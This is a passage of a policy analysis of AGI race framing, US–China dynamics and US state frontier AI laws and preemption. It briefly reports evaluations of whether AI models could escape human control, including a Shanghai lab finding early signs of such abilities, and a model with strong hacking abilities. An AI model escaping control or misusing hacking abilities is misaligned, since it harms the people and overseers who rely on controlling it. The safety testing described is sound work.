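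More seriously, none of the recommendations mentioned AI safety, alignment or evaluation, although one asked for an investigation of the safety testing of medical devices and consumer products from China. Aschenbrenner had wanted a government project partly because he did not trust companies to handle the danger, but the commissioners did not give that reason when they proposed one.

Situational Awareness may have supplied the wording of the commission's proposal or made it sound less eccentric. The timing fits, but cannot show this on its own. Aschenbrenner had predicted that officials would soon be asking whether the country needed an "AGI Manhattan Project", but comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were common by then, and the commission's job is to look for ways in which China might get ahead. Helberg explained the proposal to Reuters by saying that countries that exploit new technology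 first can shift the balance of power, an argument much older than the essay. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025 and found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

### Would a Manhattan Project make America safer?

The best-known reply was *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. The paper argued that if the United States tried to build a weapon that could dominate China, China would first spy on the project and then sabotage it, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. The project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous buildings and power supplies. A project meant to bring lasting security could therefore start a war.

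"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a country has little to gain from a bid for dominance if it knows that rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It also recommends that governments keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and that the US make more of its own chips. It accepts competition with China but opposes trying to win outright.

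Karl Mueller's paper in the Perry World House collection helps explain a weakness in their plan. Deterrence by retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked, and sabotage can be covert. Mueller also points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government may strike first if it wrongly believes that a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. So Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons could be dangerous even if Fearon is right that it is false.

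Aschenbrenner defends his essay by arguing that governments would notice AGI anyway. This is plausible, because the chip export controls predated the essay and each more capable model drew attention to the technology. On this view, the essay could only change when officials noticed, and he thought a couple of extra years would let them secure the laboratories and plan a competent project. He looked to the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Officials responded so slowly that Szilard thought they had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

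But Einstein's letter was private, and Szilard was known for urging physicists to keep their results secret, whereas Aschenbrenner published his warning online. He wrote that American laboratories had a chance to improve their security because China's leaders probably did not yet grasp the importance of AGI and so were not spying as hard as they could. A public essay can alert Beijing as well as Washington. Whether early warning helps therefore depends on what each government does with the extra time, and improving security takes a long time.

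### What came of it

According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by 21 May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The government had loosened export controls on chips, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. The nearest thing to the commission's proposal was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, not AGI. The mission counts as racing because it is a state programme partly motivated by rivalry, but its only link to Aschenbrenner or the commission is the comparison to the Manhattan Project.

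There is also little evidence that Situational Awareness improved security. War on the Rocks, drawing on Gladstone's April 2025 report, described serious weaknesses at every stage of AI development, including attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, but under a policy it had published in 2023, before the essay appeared. RAND has since set out five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, the security problem Aschenbrenner thought companies neglected most. No company is required to reach these levels, and they extend RAND's earlier work on model weights, which he had cited as the best public guide.

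Strategists have also moved away from a single push for AGI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy that would keep several options open for the United States and fund AI safety and technology for verifying international agreements as well as national security. Like the commission's report, this strategy is only advice. Aschenbrenner expected the government project in 2027 or 2028, so his prediction could still come true.

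## How US and Chinese elites react to each other's interest in AGI

If officials in Beijing took Aschenbrenner's essay as a guide to American policy, they might start the Chinese project he warned about, and Americans would then have proof that he was right. Many writers on US–China relations fear a loop like this, and some think it has already begun.

### How a spiral would work

A spiral could start if American officials believe, rightly or wrongly, that China is trying to build AGI first. They restrict chip sales to China and fund American laboratories, which they consider defensive steps. Chinese leaders conclude from this that the United States wants to dominate them, and spend more on their own chips and models. The Americans then cite that spending as proof that China was racing all along. International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma, because the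 steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

The US and China can push each other to accelerate even if neither wants a race. In a RAND model of the AGI race, each country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of reaching AGI first against the perceived risks. Because these are perceptions, a false belief about the rival can set off a spiral of acceleration as easily as a true one.

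The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson devised the classic equations for arms races. Applied to AGI, with x as American effort and y as Chinese effort, they are

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, and a and b measure how much the cost of existing effort holds each country back. g and h cover every other reason to build AI, including customers and technical breakthroughs. If g and h stay constant, effort levels off when k × l is smaller than a × b and grows without limit when k × l is larger. A spiral therefore requires both countries to react. If China ignored what the Americans did, l would be zero, but Chinese spending might still rise alongside American spending because the same breakthroughs increase both g and h.

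Nobody can measure these numbers precisely for AI, but we can use them to decide what evidence to look for. A spiral is likely if, when there is little technical news, a government changes its plans after a rival's speech or programme and cites the rival as its reason. An overreaction to a false report would be even better evidence, since the technology could not explain it. If countries with no rival to fear make similar plans, technical news is the more likely cause. Companies and officials may also use the rival as a pretext for something they already wanted, in which case they would carry on even if the rival stopped.

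### AlphaGo, the 2017 plan and the chip controls

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. More than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. The technologist Kai-Fu Lee said the match set off an "artificial intelligence fever" in China. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in China.

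Two months later China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030 and to build "China's first-mover advantage". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019, in *AGI*) quoted this phrase in a talk on racing and cooperation, alongside Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world".

China's July 2017 AI plan looks mostly like a response to the technology. AlphaGo was a technical achievement, and no American official had threatened China with it. Canada, which had no superpower rival to worry about, had announced a national AI strategy four months before China did. Still, watching a foreign machine win an ancient Chinese game probably added to the urgency.

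The American reaction looks more like the start of a spiral, because Americans were responding to a Chinese document. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". That same year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

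Some other warnings also look like pretexts. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a privacy scandal at Facebook, he argued that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the US fall behind Chinese competitors.

In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted chip exports the following year. According to Transformer, it did so partly because officials thought the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Axios later reported that Biden's senior officials privately described every move as a way to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

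Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that by May 2025 China had retaliated with measures that included bans on exporting some critical minerals, and the technology company Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain at home. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* calls the controls and China's escalating response "a snowball effect". The restrictions may even have helped Chinese industry. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* cites analysts who think earlier US restrictions on other technologies sped up Chinese progress by forcing the country to rely on itself, but it acknowledges that nobody can know what would have happened without them.

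The dispute over chips is the clearest case of action and reaction, since both governments took specific measures and each blamed the other. But it is weaker evidence of a spiral over AGI, because China had been trying to make more of its own chips since at least 2015, and its leaders could resent being cut off from a vital import without believing in AGI.

### DeepSeek and the two action plans

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order, "which hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". At the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think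 tank, Cochrane and Dorsey (2025) argued in *“Green Computing” and Woke AI Is a Gift to China* that the West needed "vastly more carbon, not less" to power its computing and stay ahead.

Americans learned about both the technology and their rival from R1, so it is hard to tell which they were reacting to. But R1 did not cause the decision Sacks was defending. Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, and his party had promised to do so in its platform six months earlier.

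The US government also didn't steadily tighten its export controls afterwards, as one would expect in a spiral. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but by December it was willing to let China buy the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this kind of loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently raced. In China, much of the excitement about R1 went into applications, as companies added DeepSeek's models to products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners.

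The two governments published AI plans three days apart in July 2025. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. *Against racing to AGI* quotes another line, that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Li Qiang, China's premier, presented the Chinese plan at a conference in Shanghai and called for "global solidarity". He also warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, which sounded like a criticism of the United States.

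According to Transformer, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant at the conference complain that the first line of the American plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account of another's remark, but it is rare direct evidence that race framing in Washington can weaken those who argue for caution in Beijing.

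The Americans who talked most about the AI race in 2025 were not always thinking of AGI. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning would mean a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Belief in AGI had helped to motivate Biden's policy towards China, but Trump's officials still described AI as a race without that belief. The American race narrative therefore does not depend on publicity about AGI, though such publicity may have strengthened it.

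### From the Genesis Mission to China's export controls

Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, an AI programme for science, describes a race for global technology dominance but does not set AGI as the goal. In March 2026, the Chinese government promised in its 15th Five-Year Plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Communist Party had adopted its proposals for the plan in October 2025, a month before Trump's order, though an American might take the promise as Beijing's answer to Genesis. Transformer interprets the cautious wording as a sign that China has not committed to any particular approach.

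American officials did not become less competitive. A June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, includes clips of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China is "trailing substantially". If China is that far behind, its progress alone does little to explain Burgum's alarm.

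On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they would ban exports of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data, and in AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. They would restrict exports of other items, such as designs for three-dimensional AI chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would not cover open-source technology that is already public, or foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps.

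The commerce ministry told reporters that the revision "does not target any specific country or region", but Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that "certain countries" were restricting China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. He seemed to be responding to American chip controls. The US government was also moving to limit the use of Chinese open models, and in July Trivium China, a consultancy, described the two governments as "squeezing from opposite ends of the pipeline".

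The ministry also said the controls were meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. The American model's abilities therefore encouraged both caution and imitation, regardless of what anyone said about AGI.

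Export controls do not by themselves make China build AGI faster. But if they make Chinese laboratories more secretive, American officials will have to guess more about what those laboratories are doing. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as in the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

### Do China's leaders want AGI?

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian suggests first deciding what "AGI" and "China" mean. The term "AGI" is so fashionable in Shanghai that someone has opened an "AGI Bar", which makes fun of the hype. The Chinese phrase for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", so a promise to explore it may mean something less dramatic in Beijing than in San Francisco.

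Most of the public evidence suggests that China's leadership cares mainly about industrial use. The AI+ Initiative, the country's broadest AI strategy, aims to spread AI through the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planners compare AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan, a Brookings researcher, writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Beijing "seems not to care" about the race to AGI. Chan also notes in the newsletter High Capacity that Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" at a special Politburo session in 2025 without mentioning AGI.

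Spending supports the same conclusion. When Transformer compared the two companies, Zhipu, a Chinese company whose leaders talk openly about AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The Chinese government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require.

This may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits a country with strong factories and plenty of specialised data. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals, so relying entirely on scale would make little sense for them. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China's priorities could change once it has more chips. Some prominent Chinese scientists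 also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A serious Chinese attempt at AGI might therefore involve many robots, and Americans looking for giant data centres could miss it.

Some evidence points the other way. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a podcaster who visited Beijing in 2024 and heard of national plans to build data centres and make chips so that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. The podcaster did not name the sources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) mentions a 1-trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics, and cites reports that the authorities had told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling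 to the United States. Both measures show that Beijing takes AI seriously, but a government interested only in industry might do the same.

DeepSeek is a stronger example. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the company was now partly state-owned and that its valuation depended on expected government support. DeepSeek wants to build AGI, and is adding images and other kinds of data to its models because it thinks AGI will need them. Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", which is close to what most Americans mean by the term. So the Chinese state has a stake in at least one company trying to build AGI, even though the leadership has not made AGI a national priority.

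### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, is the best-known critic of the race narrative. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He finds that the strong version of the narrative, in which both countries are racing for lasting dominance, comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it. For example, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plans mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly between American companies.

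Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because acting on it could make it true. If Americans cut corners on safety and refuse to cooperate because they believe China is racing, Chinese leaders may decide they have to race too. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), he and Kristy Loke argued that China had "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks" and that the United States was wasting the opportunity. In June 2026, a group of British experts similarly said that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

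Some of these writers rely on the same evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for part of their case. But other China specialists, including Chan, have also concluded that Beijing is not focused on a race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests, because he and Loke accept that the two countries will compete over AI as they do in other fields.

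The argument is weaker when it predicts that the story will come true. Americans have warned about an AI race with China since 2017. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the prophecy already seemed to be fulfilling itself, but his examples, DeepSeek's success and Huawei's work on chips, do not show that the government was pursuing AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Part of their evidence was that AI lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, a point weakened a little by the draft export controls China published that month. Still, nine years of American talk of a race have not produced a visible Chinese AGI project, so in Richardson's terms l has been small, at least for AGI.

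Chinese leaders may have reacted so little to American interest in AGI because they did not believe AGI was close or decisive, and that could change quickly. Dean Ball, who helped draft the American action plan, said in a December 2025 interview quoted in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that China did not strike him as very "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. He worried about what would happen if China became convinced, because latecomers pay more to catch up and "dangerous outcomes are very possible".

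If Ball is right, the main danger of publicity about AGI is that it could convince China's leaders, who have so far been mostly indifferent, to take AGI seriously. Triolo describes how Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes American companies' most advanced chips, if it came to think those companies were close to AGI. To do so, China's leaders would have to believe both that AGI was near and that it would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage. A warning that AGI could escape everyone's control supports only the first of these beliefs.

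### Can concern about safety spread in the same way?

A reverse spiral would begin if one country took the dangers of AI seriously enough to restrain its own companies or pay for testing. The other might then conclude that the dangers were real, or at least that it could be careful too without falling behind.

There are some signs that Chinese AI developers and the government are paying more attention to safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. But that autumn, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government safety framework released in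 September added the risk of losing control of AI. Thorbecke attributes the pressure to address safety partly to debates abroad and increasingly to concern within China.

Shared technical news can explain much of this, as it can much of the supposed race. Mythos gave Beijing a reason to worry about hacking whether or not Americans were worried. A developer that wants foreign customers also has a commercial reason to publish safety tests. The clearest sign of influence from abroad may be that in February 2025 Chinese research bodies, with government support, launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. But the international network of institutes did not admit Chinese members, as The Wire China points out, so cooperation did not follow.

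US and Chinese diplomats have had one modest success on AI. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the most significant result was Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. China had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear forces, and Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* suggests that anxiety about AI overcame this reluctance "in a small way". But the agreement grew out of years of unofficial dialogue and quiet diplomacy, so it is better evidence that attention from elites helps AI governance than that public campaigns do.

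Suspicion can stop concern about AI from spreading between the US and China. Chinese officials have publicly dismissed warnings about existential threats as American fearmongering. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, the head of a Meta-funded advocacy group said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Evidence from a country's own researchers is harder to dismiss in this way. For example, a Shanghai laboratory recently tested five leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found early signs of the abilities that AI would need to escape human control.

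## US frontier AI laws and the fight over preemption

After Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, no federal rule required companies to guard against catastrophic harm from frontier models. California and New York have since passed laws that do. These states' bills are a useful test of whether binding law needs public attention, because the most famous one failed. The industry's allies have repeatedly tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws, which is known as federal preemption.

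### SB 1047 and its successors

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

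Few state bills become as well known as this one. Bengio, Musk, the actors' union and more than a hundred Hollywood artists supported it, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress. OpenAI argued that the bill might drive engineers out of California and that Congress should make such rules instead. Anthropic won amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Polls commissioned by supporters found large majorities in favour, while one commissioned by the state's chamber of commerce found more people against the bill than for it.

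The legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller models used in risky settings and give the public a false sense of security. He supported some other AI laws, and that same month had signed bills to protect actors from digital copies of themselves and to restrict election deepfakes.

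When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener built these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and trade groups opposed it, but the fight was much quieter than the one over SB 1047.

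In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, their version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it that December.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (signed) |
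|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | In the legislature's version, but not the final law |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million (originally $10 million and $30 million) |

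The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that the bills that became law were weaker. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor a year apart, but only SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Governor Hochul of New York would not sign a bill with a similar ban until the ban was removed. The two governors therefore accepted almost the same law, which companies could follow largely by writing down and publishing what several of them already did.

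The expert group also helped by giving Newsom a text that did not come from the campaign he had turned down, and Li's membership made that text harder for the industry to dismiss. The politics had also changed by September 2025. Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI and had passed no rules of its own, so a Democratic governor could sign SB 53 as a response to Washington. Three bills are too few to show how much each of these influences mattered.

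None of them required voters to care much about AI. SB 53 passed under something close to Culpepper's quiet politics and, as his theory would predict, the industry could accept it. Still, the fame of SB 1047 may have made SB 53 possible. A governor can reject an obscure bill and forget about it, but film stars and some of the world's best-known AI scientists had backed SB 1047, and Newsom offered an alternative the same day he rejected it. He might have appointed the experts anyway, since he had already shown an interest in AI policy.

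### How the moratorium lost 99–1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House by a single vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, made the moratorium a condition for states to receive some federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had already objected to the House version, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. They wanted to keep their own laws, such as those on deepfakes and fraud.

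Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was decisive. Her state has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. A day later she abandoned the deal, saying the provision could let technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

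The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Once Blackburn withdrew, it was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A handful of Republicans who had joined the Democrats before then decided the outcome, and they talked mostly about children, artists and the rights of states.

A few opponents did have more powerful AI in mind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long when AI could change the world within two. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium, said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, though she also defended states' rights in the same statement. Groups worried about catastrophic risk lobbied against the moratorium too, as part of a coalition that included child-safety campaigners and unions. The moratorium would probably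 have failed even if nobody had mentioned AGI. But the five-year version might well have passed if Blackburn had kept to her deal, and it would have stopped SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which neither of her exemptions covered.

Republicans soon tried again. In November they were seeking support for new preemption language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Party leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill but left it out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules, with an exemption for child-safety laws, a cause that had helped to defeat the moratorium,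 but none for frontier safety laws.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week. But an order can discourage other states from legislating, because a lawsuit is expensive and a poor state may need the broadband money.

### China as an argument against regulation

Supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules now to gain a lead and deal with the risks later. Abiri documents how widely politicians and companies used this argument. When Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google asked the White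 House for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security.

Some people who used the China argument also warned about AI's dangers. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, but argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House supported maintaining American "dominance" in AI. This is some evidence for the critics of publicity, since officials heard about the danger and the race from the same witness. But Cruz could make his argument without believing in AGI.

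Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, then asks whether giving up regulation would improve it. It would do so only if a temporary gain in speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed development enough to matter, and the benefits of leading outweighed the dangers of deploying AI with few safeguards.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index to show that leads do not last. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models near the top of a test will score similarly even if one is much better at harder work. Someone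 who expects an intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner does, would say that a lead of a few months could be enough. Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits.

The evidence that regulation does not slow companies down is mixed. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorise firms by 40% by letting them try out products under supervision. The median time that American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples show that better regulators work faster, but they don't show that regulated companies are faster than unregulated ones. Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets, not AI, in which 57% of institutional investors said that clear rules would help the market grow. One of his Chinese examples suggests that regulation does slow companies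 down, since Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it.

If an American state agency could hold up a frontier model for six months, companies would have a serious complaint, whether or not the delay was worthwhile. SB 53 gives no agency that power. It requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, which might occupy a few dozen employees at companies that spend billions on each generation of models. The China argument is therefore much weaker against SB 53 than against SB 1047, which could have blocked a release.

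Abiri argues that a country that removes safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and eventually systems that nobody can control, while its rivals soon copy the technology. This security argument depends more than the rest of his case on AI being very dangerous. A senator who thinks of AI as ordinary software has little reason to accept it until someone convinces them of the danger.

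Abiri writes that linking AI to national security creates a "nearly irresistible" argument against meaningful regulation. The moratorium's defeat is a counterexample. Its backers had the support of the White House, the largest companies and the committee chairman, but they lost to opponents who talked about children and country music. The national security argument still appeared in opinion columns a year later. Harsanyi (2026), in *The case against AI hysteria*, warned that AI doomerism could frighten Americans into bad policy and into needlessly giving up technological leadership to China.

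### Congress in 2026

By June 2026 supporters of preemption were offering concessions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years instead of ten. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

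The federal draft included audits, which SB 53 lacks, so a safety advocate could reasonably have preferred it to the state law it would replace. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected to losing state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A year earlier, supporters of preemption had offered no federal safeguards. Their new offer of audits suggests that defeating the moratorium had strengthened the states' bargaining position.

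AI drew much more attention in September, after a series of warnings from inside the industry. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, but Congress was not acting, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick way for them to do it. By the November elections, Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor preemption. SB 53 had been in force since January, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027.

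### The money in the midterms

The industry had also begun spending on elections. In August 2025, a month after the moratorium's defeat, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its largest donors were Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The network wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), its backers also wanted to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules.

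A rival network, Public First, supported stronger safeguards. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's associated nonprofit. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

Estimates of the total differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker, gives $72.3 million, of which groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The cryptocurrency industry spent far more than either side, about $170 million (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say*). Official records don't show everything the AI money bought.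 Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York City. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A state legislator considering an AI bill could conclude from his case that sponsoring it would attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, or that it would attract even more in support.

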